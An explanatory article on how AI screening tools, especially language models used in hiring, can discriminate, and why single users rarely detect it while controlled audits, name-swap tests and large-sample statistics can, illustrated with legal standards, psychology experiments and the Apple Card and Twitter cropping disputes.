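# Discrimination by AI models: what individual users can notice and what controlled audits reveal

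## How a model can discriminate, and who sees what

An AI model discriminates when it treats people differently according to a protected characteristic, or when its decisions affect groups differently along those lines. A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids employers to base decisions. Much of the concern is about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation of the text they receive. Employers use them to sort job applications, and researchers have also tried them on credit files and emergency-room cases.

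*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) says language models appeal to employers because application volumes keep growing and the models can handle unstructured text and give reasons that a person can read. It also says that roughly 90% of employers "allegedly" rely on AI tools to filter or rank candidates, but that figure covers AI screening in general, not just language models.

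### From application to decision

Many applications arrive in an applicant-tracking system, software that collects them, builds a profile of each candidate and tracks the candidate through the stages of selection. A language model can be part of that system. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes tools that extract skills and employment histories from applications and assess them against qualifications that a recruiter has approved.

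In the simplest case, the model receives a job advert, an application and an instruction. For their tests in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) wrote a short instruction that tells the model to act as an HR hiring manager, presents one job posting and one candidate profile, and asks whether the candidate should go forward to a phone screen. The model must answer only yes or no, without a score or an explanation.

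In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) ran a fuller test on real applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district. As far as they knew, the district itself used no such tool. For each applicant, the model received the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of recorded interview answers. It then summarized the candidate's qualifications and gave ratings from 1 to 5 for experience, professionalism and fit, plus an overall rating from "definitely do not hire" to "definitely hire". The researchers turned the overall rating into a decision by choosing a cut-off. At a cut-off of 4, everyone rated 4 or 5 goes forward.

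Whether discrimination shows up in a model's decisions can depend on the cut-off score. Suppose a model gives the same application a 4 under one name and a 3 under another. If the passing score is 4, only the first version passes. Both versions pass if it is 3 and fail if it is 5, so in those cases the difference is visible only in the scores.

A model can also compare candidates with each other. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked for judgments on the same applications in three forms: a rating from 1 to 5, a yes or no, and a priority order of four candidates with ties allowed. In a strict ranking, unlike in ratings or yes-or-no answers, moving one candidate up moves another down.

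An employer may require a recruiter to approve each recommendation, or may feed the output into an automatic rule. Vohra and Ravikiran describe automated workflows that pass the outcome to the next stage without a person reading every case. The model can still affect the decision when a recruiter has to approve it. Roy and colleagues observe that screening can influence which applications get attention, and how candidates are characterized, before a recruiter looks at them.

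A job application can signal race or sex without stating either, through a first name, a pronoun or membership in a women's engineering society, and the model computes its answer from the whole text. Conventional screening algorithms learned from human ratings of earlier applicants, so an investigator could look for bias in those ratings. Gaebler and colleagues explain that a language model needs no such ratings, only its general training and a high-level description of the task. Any link between a name and a judgment may therefore come from the general training text, or from "alignment", the later stage of training in which developers adjust a model toward answers they consider desirable. Gaebler and colleagues describe alignment as key to preventing openly discriminatory output, but say it can leave traces of bias that are hard to predict.

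Deleting an applicant's name is an incomplete precaution, because other details can still suggest gender or ethnicity. The applicant may have held a job that mostly women do, or may use a dialect that readers associate with one ethnic group.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognizes two forms of discrimination, and a screening tool can produce either one without the other. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact, also called adverse impact, occurs when a rule or tool selects one group at a markedly lower rate, regardless of intent. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) gives the example of a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall. The rule doesn't refer to sex, but it excludes far more women than men.

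European law has close counterparts. The European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably on those grounds. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification.

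A hypothetical delivery firm advertises for a dispatcher and receives applications from 100 women and 100 men. It considers two ways of using a language model.

In the first case, the firm instructs the model to reject anyone with an employment gap of more than a year. The model advances the 60 men and 40 women without such a gap and rejects everyone else. A rejected woman would still have been rejected if she had applied under a man's name, because her record would show the same gap.

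In the second case, the firm drops that rule and asks the model for an overall judgment of each candidate's experience. On experience alone, 50 women and 40 men would advance. But the model rates candidates with women's names slightly lower, so it rejects ten women who were close to the cutoff and advances 40 women and 40 men.

| | Employment-break rule | Overall judgment, with a penalty for women's names |
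|---|---|---|
| Women advanced, of 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Men advanced, of 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Women's rate divided by men's rate | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Rejected women whom the model would have advanced under a man's name | 0 | 10 |

The first tool shows disparate impact without disparate treatment. Its ratio of 0.67 is below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. The second tool's totals match exactly, so it shows no disparate impact, but ten women lost a chance because of their names, which is disparate treatment.

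Neither finding settles a lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service notes that a statistical gap alone does not create liability. Applicants would have to show that the employment-break rule caused the gap. The firm could then defend the rule as job-related and necessary to the business, but the applicants could still win by proving that a less discriminatory rule would serve the same need. The U.S. Justice Department argued in June 2026 that this form of liability, known as disparate impact, may exceed constitutional limits, though its opinion left the statute and private lawsuits in place, according to *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, a report from SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals.

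### The counterfactual question

The last row of the table shows whether this application would have been treated differently if the group signal alone had changed. This question, which underlies disparate treatment, is called counterfactual because it concerns something that did not happen.

US courts use a version of it. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about employees fired for being gay or transgender, the US Supreme Court's majority described the test for causation as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Sex need not be the only cause of the decision, or even the main one. In the dispatcher example, the ten women were borderline candidates whose thin experience also contributed to their rejection, but their sex still made the difference. The European directive uses the same comparison. It compares a person's treatment with how another person "is,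 has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation, so the other person need not exist.

The Court also said that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects individuals, not group averages. Its example was an employer who fires a woman, Hannah, for being insufficiently feminine and a man, Bob, for being insufficiently masculine. The employer may have treated men and women equally as groups, but it has discriminated against both Hannah and Bob. Equal totals are no defense for the second dispatcher tool either.

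Intent is one complication when a model makes the decision. The US Supreme Court requires a difference in treatment to be intentional before it counts legally as disparate treatment, and it is not obvious whose intent that would be when a firm relies on a model without knowing how it tends to behave. A test can show only that the signal changed the output, and "disparate treatment" has that narrower meaning here when it describes a model's output rather than an employer's liability.

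It can also be hard to change only the name. If Daniel becomes Danielle on a résumé that also lists the captaincy of a men's rowing team, the new version is inconsistent. If the team is changed too, the two résumés differ in more than the name. Someone has to decide which details signal gender and which are qualifications, and two careful people could decide differently.

The counterfactual question can reveal a preference for either group, and both count as discrimination. A model might lower its rating for a woman's name or raise it, and might prefer Black applicants to equally qualified White ones or the reverse. Gao and colleagues agree that a screener that systematically favors either group fails the requirement of equal treatment. US law takes the same position. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a rule that had required majority-group plaintiffs to meet a higher standard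 of evidence than other plaintiffs, as described in SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*.

### Four positions

People see different evidence depending on their relationship to the process. That evidence determines whether they could tell that something was wrong with either dispatcher tool.

An applicant sees only their own outcome. Each of the ten women in the second case receives a rejection, as do 50 women and 60 men who would have been rejected under any name. She cannot tell from her letter whether her case differs from theirs. She does not see her rating, the other applications or the instruction to the model, and she may not know that a model was involved. Applicants can pool their cases in court, as they have done against Workday, whose screening software is widely used by large American employers. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California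 ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not decide whether the claims are true.

The operator is the person or firm that runs a model in a decision process, for instance a recruiter who uses it to sort applications. Operators see far more than applicants do, but the candidates they see differ in schooling, experience, writing style and much else besides their names, so there is always some other reason why one advanced and another did not. The ten rejected women were all close to the cutoff, and a recruiter who opened their files would find each rejection defensible. A recruiter who reads only the shortlist would not open those files. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, warns that AI screening can reject qualified people for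 reasons that no one, including the employer, can adequately explain. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

The vendor that sells a tool, or a regulator with the power to demand its records, can compare how many people from each group applied and how many advanced. These counts expose the employment-break rule, at 60 men to 40 women, but not the penalty for women's names, where the counts are equal at 40 each. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a difference in selection rates among the teaching applications they studied may come from the model or from real differences between the groups who applied, and that the cause cannot be determined from the rates alone. The records are also useful only if somebody knows who belongs to which group. Gaebler and colleagues had no self-reported data on race or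 gender and had to code both by hand from the interview videos.

Only an experimenter sees both versions of the same application, identical except for the signal, and can compare what the model does with each. Language models suit this kind of test because they can read each version in a fresh session with no memory of the other, whereas a recruiter will probably recognize a résumé the second time. The experiment would expose the ten lost applications in the second dispatcher tool. It would find nothing in the first, because changing the name doesn't remove the gaps in an employment record. It would also miss a model that receives applications without names and picks up the applicant's group from some other detail that the experimenter didn't change. The result applies only to the model, instruction and form of answer tested, and an outside experimenter often has to guess what instruction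 a real employer uses.

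## What one person can notice while using a model

Suppose a recruiter uses a language model to screen 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups. In the long run, the model advances 25% of the first group and 23% of the second. The difference between these rates, which researchers call the callback gap, is 2 percentage points. Among these 200 applicants, the recruiter can expect the model to advance two more people from the first group than from the second.

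The counts in any one batch will stray from those averages, because a different 200 people could have applied. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance. For the gap between two separate groups of 100, it is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 100 + 0.23 × 0.77 / 100) ≈ 0.06

or about 6 percentage points, three times the gap itself. In roughly a third of such batches, the disfavored group would come out ahead.

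A formal test would help very little. Most researchers test at the 5% level, which means accepting a false alarm in one of every twenty comparisons where no gap exists. With 100 applicants per group, such a test would flag this real gap only about 6% of the time. That figure is the test's statistical power, the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size if the difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and the number of applicants needed in each group is then

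(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.23 × 0.77) / 0.02² ≈ 7,150

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many applicants.

| Share advanced in each group | Callback gap | Applicants needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 25% and 23% | 2 points | 7,150 |
| 25% and 20% | 5 points | 1,090 |
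| 25% and 15% | 10 points | 250 |
| 25% and 10% | 15 points | 100 |

At 200 applicants per vacancy, the first row requires 72 vacancies. A recruiter who fills one a month would need six years, and the vendor would probably replace the model long before then. With a single batch of 200, the recruiter has a good chance of detecting a gap only if the model advances one group at well under half the rate of the other.

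A 2-point gap can still affect many people. If a vendor's customers together screen a million applicants with the same model, half from each group, 10,000 fewer people would advance from the second group than from the first, though no single customer would have seen anything unusual.

The calculation also understates the recruiter's difficulty, because it assumes that the recruiter keeps a count, knows each applicant's group and receives equally qualified applicants from both groups.

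### Judging one case at a time

Many recruiters read applications one at a time and form an impression without keeping a count. In *Cognitive biases in the perception of discrimination* (1986) and later work, the psychologist Faye Crosby and her colleagues studied how well people detect discrimination from evidence in different formats. *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them*, a University of Michigan news report by Gilbert, describes a design that several of these experiments shared. Students read about a hypothetical company that discriminated by sex in all ten of its departments. Half received the sex, performance and salary data in one large table, and half received the same data one department at a time. The students with the table were much more likely to spot the discrimination.

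A plausible reason is that a pay gap in any single department can have an innocent explanation. The man who earns more may have been there longer, or the woman may have had a weak year. Such explanations become hard to believe when the same gap appears in ten departments, but a reader who sees the departments one at a time has to remember the earlier ones to notice the pattern.

Some kinds of unfairness are also harder to notice than others. In a 1994 experiment, *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, participants saw the qualifications and salaries of women and men in ten departments. They easily detected cases in which the better-qualified gender in a department earned less. They had more trouble when the better-qualified gender earned more but the size of the gap was unfair, for example, when much better qualified women earned only slightly more than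 the men. A screening model that slightly lowers one group's ratings resembles the harder case, because it still rates strong candidates above weak ones and no single comparison looks absurd.

The format in which people see cases can even change which facts they take into account. *Beyond the incident* (2024) covers six experiments on repeated discrimination. In two of them, participants perceived stronger discrimination when the victims had little control over their situation, but the effect was significant only when participants saw the cases in a table rather than one after another.

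Applicants have even less to go on than recruiters. Each sees a single case, and a rejected applicant usually has nobody to compare themselves with. Gilbert also describes two studies from the 1980s in which Crosby's team surveyed 182 men and 163 women of comparable age, education, training and job level. The women earned significantly less on average, and most of them regarded sex discrimination as a serious social problem, but only 13 thought they were personally shortchanged along with other women. Women who compared themselves with mostly male groups felt discriminated against, while those who compared themselves with other women in their field felt satisfied.

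### Reading only the shortlist

A recruiter who looks only at the candidates a model has advanced also faces a framing problem, which Hsee and Li examined in ten experiments in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination* (2022). They told participants how many members of two groups had applied and that the decision-maker had accepted half of all candidates. They then told some participants the make-up of the accepted candidates and others the make-up of the rejected ones. Both sets of participants had the same information, since they could work out either figure from the other.

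In one experiment, 448 Americans read about a school principal who was hiring teachers. Women made up 20% of the applicants, 20% of those hired and 20% of those rejected, and the two groups were equally qualified. The principal had hired half of the women and half of the men. Participants who saw the list of hires judged that the principal had discriminated against women, while those who saw the list of rejections judged that the same principal had discriminated against men.

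Hsee and Li explain the result by two habits. People neglect the side they do not see, even when they could easily infer it. They also expect the side they do see to be evenly split. When the researchers asked a separate sample of 154 Americans what share of women would be ideal in the same case, the median answer was 50%, although women were only a fifth of the applicants. In their model, an observer of the accepted candidates perceives discrimination against the smaller group to the extent that its share falls below 50%. An observer of the rejected candidates perceives it to the extent that the share rises above 50%. The predicted difference between the two judgments is

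100% − 2 × (the smaller group's share of applicants)

It is 60 points when that share is 20%, and zero when the applicants divide evenly.

The effect also appeared when the decision-maker actually discriminated. In a layoff scenario, Southerners were 30% of the candidates but only 10% of those accepted and 50% of those rejected. Participants responded to this disparity, but they rated discrimination against Southerners higher when they saw the accepted candidates (8.07 on average) than when they saw the rejected ones (6.57).

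A shortlist with equal numbers of men and women can wrongly reassure a recruiter. Suppose 140 women and 60 men apply, and a model advances 25 of each. It has advanced 18% of the women and 42% of the men. In a field where few women apply, a fair model produces a mostly male shortlist, and a recruiter who sees only that list may wrongly suspect the model. The recruiter can avoid both errors by dividing the number of women and men who advanced by the number of each who applied.

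### Sensitivity and response bias

How often people perceive discrimination is a poor guide to how well they detect it. A person who flags every decision as discriminatory will catch all the discrimination there is, but won't distinguish discriminatory decisions from others. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity from response bias. Sensitivity is the ability to tell cases with evidence of discrimination from cases without it. Response bias is the tendency to give one answer rather than the other, whatever the evidence.

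Signal detection theory places the evidence in each case on a single scale. Discriminatory and fair cases form two overlapping bell curves on that scale, and the distance between their centers is the observer's sensitivity. The observer sets a threshold and calls everything above it discrimination. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also accuses more innocent decision-makers, and raising it does the reverse, so only greater sensitivity reduces both kinds of error.

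Separating the two takes many judgments on cases where the right answer is known, but most earlier experiments used only a few cases, often just one. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (2026), Jakob, Shechter and colleagues therefore used a longer task about pay raises. Participants first learned how a company decided on raises. For each anonymous employee, they saw three performance scores, predicted the decision and then saw the actual one. The hidden rule was that employees got a raise if their scores averaged more than 3.5. Participants moved on only after predicting 18 of 20 consecutive decisions correctly.

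Participants then heard that employees had complained of bias, and reviewed 256 decisions. For each one, they saw a name, a portrait, the three scores and the panel's decision, and judged whether the decision was probably biased and needed a closer look. Most scores were close to the cutoff. In the first experiment, with 247 people, the panel denied raises to half of the women who deserved them and gave raises to half of the men who did not. All its other decisions were correct.

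People did reasonably well. Under the theory, the average results correspond to flagging about 75% of the unjust decisions and 16% of the just ones. Because just decisions were three times as common, about two in five flags would have been mistaken.

Harm mostly changed the threshold for flagging a decision. Participants flagged denied raises more readily than granted ones, whether or not the employee deserved a raise. The threshold differed by 0.24 to 0.52 units across the first three experiments, where one unit is the standard deviation of either bell curve. Sensitivity was also higher for denials, but only by 0.07 units in the experiment best able to measure it. The researchers traced the effect on the threshold to people's own idea of a fair decision. When 243 other participants made the pay decisions themselves, they tended to grant a raise if in doubt. Someone who leans that way will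 disagree with more denials than grants, and so will find more denials suspicious.

Prototypes, the shared expectations about who discriminates against whom, also shifted the threshold for flagging a decision. Participants flagged decisions more readily when a woman was refused a raise or a man received one. When the researchers made the panel favor women instead, this effect shrank to about zero but did not reverse, so participants had learned from the decisions without fully giving up their expectations. The researchers found no sign that prototypes helped participants tell just decisions from unjust ones.

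A further experiment kept the same link between gender and error, but the errors no longer fit a familiar expectation. The panel now assigned trainees to one of two equally respected departments, and when it made mistakes, it sent women to one department and men to the other. The pattern no longer had a significant effect on the participants' threshold, and their later ratings showed that they had learned much less of it. Jakob and colleagues suggest that people need an existing expectation to draw their attention to such a pattern. If they are right, a recruiter would be especially likely to miss a model's bias on a trait that nobody thinks to check.

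Participants did notice the pattern when it was large and familiar. After the 256 decisions, they rated the panel's gender bias from 0 to 4, where 2 meant no bias and higher numbers meant bias against women. The average rating was 3.01 when the panel disfavored women and 1.62 when it disfavored men. When the panel made as many errors against men as against women, the average was 2.24, slightly toward the expected bias against women.

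These participants had advantages that recruiters rarely have. They had learned the merit rule, so they could check each decision against a known right answer. Recruiters usually have no such rule, and two experienced colleagues may disagree about who deserves an interview. The panel's bias was also very large, since it denied raises to half of the deserving women and none of the deserving men. The researchers caution that hiring differs from pay raises because it depends more on predictions of future performance and far fewer people get a positive decision. All of the participants and all of the employees in the portraits were White.

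### Skewed training data

Some users can see at least part of the data a model was trained on. Chen, Jang and Sundar tested whether this helps people notice bias in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 769 people in total, using a prototype system that classified facial expressions. Penn State's account of the work, *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, describes the designs. In the first experiment, the happy faces in the training data were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. In the second, a racial group could be missing, so participants might see only white faces in both categories. The third combined these arrangements with their opposites and added a version in which race and emotion were unrelated.

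When asked whether the system treated every racial group equally, most participants in each of the three experiments reported no bias, even when race and emotion were correlated in the pictures they saw.

The third experiment recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants. The Black participants were more likely to notice the skew, mainly when Black faces represented the unhappy emotions. Being in the group that a system portrays negatively apparently made the pattern easier to see, though even these participants often missed the other kinds of skew.

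Participants judged the system to be biased once it visibly misclassified the expressions of Black people while doing well with white people. They paid little attention to the training data. Judging a system by its mistakes can work with faces, since anyone can see that the label "sad" is wrong for a smiling person. A recruiter can't check a rating of 3 out of 5 for an application in the same way, and the training text of a large language model is far too big for a recruiter to inspect.

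### Whether reviewers correct a biased recommendation

Employers often keep a person in the process who can overrule the model, and European law also relies on this safeguard. It works only if reviewers notice a bad recommendation or reach their own conclusion regardless. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 people and 1,526 hiring scenarios in *No Thoughts Just AI*.

In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. The 16 occupations ranged from housekeeper and usher to construction manager and nurse practitioner. The researchers had other people rate the work histories beforehand and kept those with the most similar ratings, so that quality would barely differ. They signaled race through names and membership in student and ethnic associations. All the candidates were men, and each participant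 compared White candidates with either Black, Asian or Hispanic ones.

The researchers simulated the AI recommendations, which let them set the bias themselves. They based the moderate bias on how actual language models had ranked such résumés. They made the extreme bias unrealistic on purpose, to find the limits of human behavior.

| Condition | Share of AI recommendations favoring White candidates |
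|---|---|
| No AI | No recommendations |
| Neutral | 50% |
| Moderate, as in actual models | 61% to 83.5%, depending on the job and the comparison group |
| Moderate, reversed | 16.5% to 39% |
| Extreme, matching stereotypes | 100% for high-status jobs, 0% for low-status jobs |
| Extreme, reversed | 0% for high-status jobs, 100% for low-status jobs |

Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose White and other candidates at similar rates. With biased recommendations, their choices closely followed the AI's, whether it favored White or other candidates and whether its bias was moderate or extreme. The most widely quoted result is that people favored the AI's preferred group up to 90% of the time. That figure almost certainly comes from the extreme conditions, because the moderate recommendations favored one group at most 83.5% of the time on average. The moderate conditions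 are more relevant to current tools, and in them reviewers still passed on most of the AI's bias.

Participants' experience with hiring or with AI made no measurable difference. Their opinions of the AI did, but those who thought its advice was poor or unimportant still followed it under some circumstances. Taking an implicit association test before the screening task could increase the selection of candidates who did not fit a job's stereotype by 13%. The test, which is common in workplace bias training, measures how quickly a person links concepts such as race and status.

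The experiment's design helps explain the reviewers' behavior. The candidates were about equally good, so participants who took the AI's advice didn't have to accept a weaker candidate, and they had little other basis for a choice. Each participant also saw only four scenarios, just two of them with biased recommendations, and so had almost no chance to spot a pattern. The result is still relevant to real hiring, where borderline candidates are also often hard to separate and a small penalty on a model's rating matters most for them. But the experiment cannot show how reviewers would treat a plainly wrong recommendation, such as one that ranked a strong candidate below a weak one.

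In an experiment published in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received advice from a discriminatory AI and others from one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Together with the finding by Wilson and colleagues on hiring experience, this makes inexperience an unlikely explanation for the failure.

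Even a careful, unprejudiced reviewer can fail in this way, because nothing in the file shows that this candidate would have done better under another name. Overruling the model at random would not help, and overruling it more often for one group would require knowing the size of the bias.

### What remains within one person's reach

One person can recognize an openly discriminatory remark. If a model writes that a mother of young children may lack commitment, the reader can object without statistics or a second application for comparison. But developers train models to avoid such remarks, so their absence is weak evidence that the model's ratings are fair. People may also hesitate to generalize from a single case. In Gilbert's account of the research on pay, people did not recognize discrimination from one instance, however blatant.

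Someone who counts outcomes can also detect a very large gap. If a model advances 25 of 100 men and 5 of 100 women, chance is an unlikely explanation and the recruiter should investigate, because the count alone doesn't reveal the cause.

The third option is to copy an application, change only the name and submit it again. Researchers call two versions a matched pair if they differ only in the signal being tested, here the name. This is the most direct check available to someone without access to a vendor's records.

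But one swap can easily mislead, because many models give different answers to the same request. A language model calculates probabilities for the possible next pieces of text and usually picks among them partly at random, so a borderline applicant may get a yes on one run and a no on the next with the same application.

If a model advances an application on 60% of runs whatever the name, a recruiter who submits it once as Emily and once as Lakisha will often get different answers. With independent runs, there is a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) that only Emily advances and the same chance that only Lakisha does, so the answers will differ in 48% of such tests even though the name has no effect. If the name does matter, and the model advances Emily on 60% of runs and Lakisha on 50%, the answers will differ in 50% of tests.

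| Result of one swap | Name has no effect (60% and 60%) | Name has an effect (60% and 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer for both | 52% | 50% |
| Only Emily advances | 24% | 30% |
| Only Lakisha advances | 24% | 20% |

The two columns are so similar that a user can hardly distinguish them with one swap. Even with a 10-point effect, half the tests would show no difference, and a fifth would show a difference in the wrong direction.

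A user could repeat the test, submitting each version many times in fresh sessions. By the same formula as before, about 385 runs per name would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 50%. Someone who can write a short program could do this, but few recruiters would do it by hand. The result would still apply to only one application and two names. The same model might treat a stronger candidate identically under both names, or it might react to something about "Emily" other than race.

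Some systems let the user turn off most of the randomness, which makes chance a less likely explanation for a changed answer. The change may still have little to do with race or gender, because almost any small edit might change the decision on a borderline application. Users can check for this by also swapping in a second name from the same group. If replacing Emily with Anne changes the answer about as often as replacing Emily with Lakisha, the swaps give little reason to suspect race.

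Reporting only some swaps can also mislead. Suppose random variation changes the answer in 5% of swaps, and a recruiter tries a swap on 20 different applications. The chance of at least one changed answer is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A screenshot of one changed pair would look like proof of discrimination to anyone who did not know about the other 19.

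## What complaints by users have got right and wrong

People who suspect that an automated system has treated them unfairly often post a screenshot or complain to a regulator, and others then come forward with similar stories. Such complaints can reveal a problem that nobody was looking for, but they are much less reliable as evidence of its cause and size. Two well-known disputes, over Apple Card credit limits and Twitter's photo cropping, let us compare users' complaints with systematic data that someone later examined. Neither system was a language model, but the users had the same difficulty as a recruiter who has swapped the name on one résumé.

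### Apple Card

In August 2019, Apple launched a credit card with Goldman Sachs, the bank that set the credit limits. On November 7, the technology entrepreneur Hansson began tweeting that his limit was 20 times his wife's. They filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where the law treats most of what a couple acquires as shared. She had the higher credit score, according to *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021). Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his limit was ten times his wife's, although they had no separate accounts or assets, according to PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner*.

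The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) examined the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch until the first complaints. It used regression analysis, which estimates how an outcome varies with one characteristic, here sex, among people who are alike in other recorded respects. The department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no violation of fair-lending law. It did not publish the variables it held equal or the size of any remaining difference, so outsiders cannot check how closely the outcomes matched.

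The department also asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained to the department. In every case the bank could point to lawful factors such as income, existing debt or missed payments.

The Apple Card's lender assessed each spouse's own credit record, and those records often differed even when a couple shared a household and a tax return. One spouse might be named on the mortgage while the other was not, or hold several cards while the other held one. Spouses could therefore differ in more than sex, but many couples wrongly believed that shared finances entitled them to equal terms. Couples often share a card by making one spouse an authorized user of the other's account. Apple Card did not allow this, so each spouse had to apply and received a separate limit, which let couples see the difference.

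The complaints were right that customer service could not explain the limits. The law required the bank to give reasons only when it refused credit altogether, and the department criticized the lack of transparency. The bank had already dropped a rule that made customers wait six months before appealing, and had raised both wives' limits to match their husbands' within days. Those quick increases are weak evidence of bias, since a bank facing bad publicity might do the same for any customer.

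The finding also leaves open the larger question of why women and men may have different credit records. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women have a mortgage in their own name, and a lender offers $20,000 to everyone with a mortgage and $5,000 to everyone else. The men's average limit is $14,000 and the women's is $9,500. A regression that holds mortgages equal finds no gap, because the lender treats women and men with the same record alike. The $4,500 difference in averages arises because fewer women have a mortgage in their own name.

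The New York State Department of Financial Services acknowledged this problem. It wrote that lenders may lawfully consider income, assets and credit history, but that past discrimination affects all of these. Credit files can also leave out repaid loans. Payday lenders, who make small, expensive short-term loans, do not typically report repayment, but unpaid loans frequently appear in a borrower's file. A person with little access to ordinary banks can therefore damage their credit score by defaulting on a payday loan but gain nothing by repaying it.

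### Twitter's image cropping

In September 2020 a researcher named Madland posted a screenshot of a Zoom call with a Black colleague. Twitter's preview cropped the picture to show only Madland, who is white. He flipped the image to swap their positions, and the preview still showed only him. Other users ran their own tests. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie explained the result, but the preview still showed him after a user swapped the two men's ties.

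The software used a model trained on eye-tracking data to predict where people would look first. It scored every part of the image and centered the preview on the highest-scoring point.

The users' tests were sensible because they changed one detail at a time and ruled out position and tie color as explanations. But they reused the same photographs of the same two men, so four previews that all show McConnell are closer to one observation than to four, and they provide little evidence about white and Black faces in general.

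The company replied that it had tested for bias before launch. The test joined two faces in one image and recorded which scored higher, 200 times for each pair of groups, and found no racial or gender bias (Twitter, *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, 2020). Company researchers then ran a much larger test, drawing 10,000 pairs for each combination of groups from a collection of celebrity photographs (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, *Image Cropping on Twitter*, 2021). *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (Twitter, 2021) compares the results with the users' concerns.

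| What users reported | What the company measured |
|---|---|
| Previews favor white people over Black people | The white person won about 54% of comparisons |
| Previews favor men over women | The woman won about 58% of comparisons |
| Previews focus on women's bodies | About 3 in 100 previews missed the head, for women and men alike |

Users were right that the software favored white faces, but the effect was far smaller than the McConnell pictures suggested. In 100 random pairs, the preview would center on the white person 54 times and the Black person 46 times. The company's first test, which used 200 pairs, was too small because it would detect a preference of that size only about one time in five.

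Users' reports got the direction of the gender bias wrong, at least for these photographs. When a preview missed the head, it usually showed something like the number on a sports shirt. The researchers checked this in only 100 photographs of each sex, so they could have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

The racial preference also depended on how the photographs were presented. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately instead of joining two, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, and the one for white women shrank. They tentatively suggest that contrast matters, because most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. In one user's 92 trials with faces on a white background, the software favored Black faces, so someone who saw only that experiment would have drawn the opposite conclusion from Madland's followers.

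Even a small difference in score could cut a person out of the preview, because the software centered the preview on a single point. Everyone who posted the same image got the same crop. Twitter decided that people should choose how to crop their own pictures, and began showing photographs of standard shape in full. The users had exaggerated the bias, but they had found a feature that the company judged to be a mistake.

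### Harms that experts did not think to test

Shen and colleagues call what happened on Twitter "everyday algorithm auditing", which they define as ordinary users detecting, understanding or investigating a system's harmful behavior through daily use. An episode typically begins when someone happens to notice an odd result and tells others. Together they propose and test explanations, and sometimes the company makes a change.

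Experts can test only for problems that occur to them, and some problems appear only in real use or are obvious only to people with a particular background. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent months removing gender and racial biases from image-captioning software. After release, the team learned that it was labeling mosques and synagogues as "churches".

A user's experience can also raise a question that a formal study then answers. Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, found her name linked with an arrest record while searching on Google, and then audited how online advertisements were delivered. The researcher Joy Buolamwini found that facial-analysis software could not detect her face unless she wore a white mask. She then measured how accurately several commercial products classified people of different genders and skin tones.

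The Twitter case is a weaker example of experts' blind spots than Shen and colleagues suggest. They write that the company missed the bias because people used the software in ways its team had not expected. But the first test had already placed Black and white faces side by side, and its small number of trials is at least as good an explanation.

Penn State's "Bias-a-Thon" contest, held in the fall of 2023, tested more directly what lay users can find. In it, 52 students and staff submitted 75 prompts that they thought had drawn biased output from AI tools, mostly ChatGPT. In *Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?*, Guo, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2024) reran 66 of the prompts on nine language models and judged 53 (80%) reproducible.

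That percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because a biased result from one of the nine models was enough for a prompt to pass. For 35 of the prompts, the researchers turned the request into a choice between two options and ran it 20 times on each model. A prompt passed if any model favored one option by more than 40 percentage points, for instance by 15 runs to 5. If all nine models had picked at random, about a third of these prompts would still have passed. The other 31 prompts passed if any model gave any biased responses.

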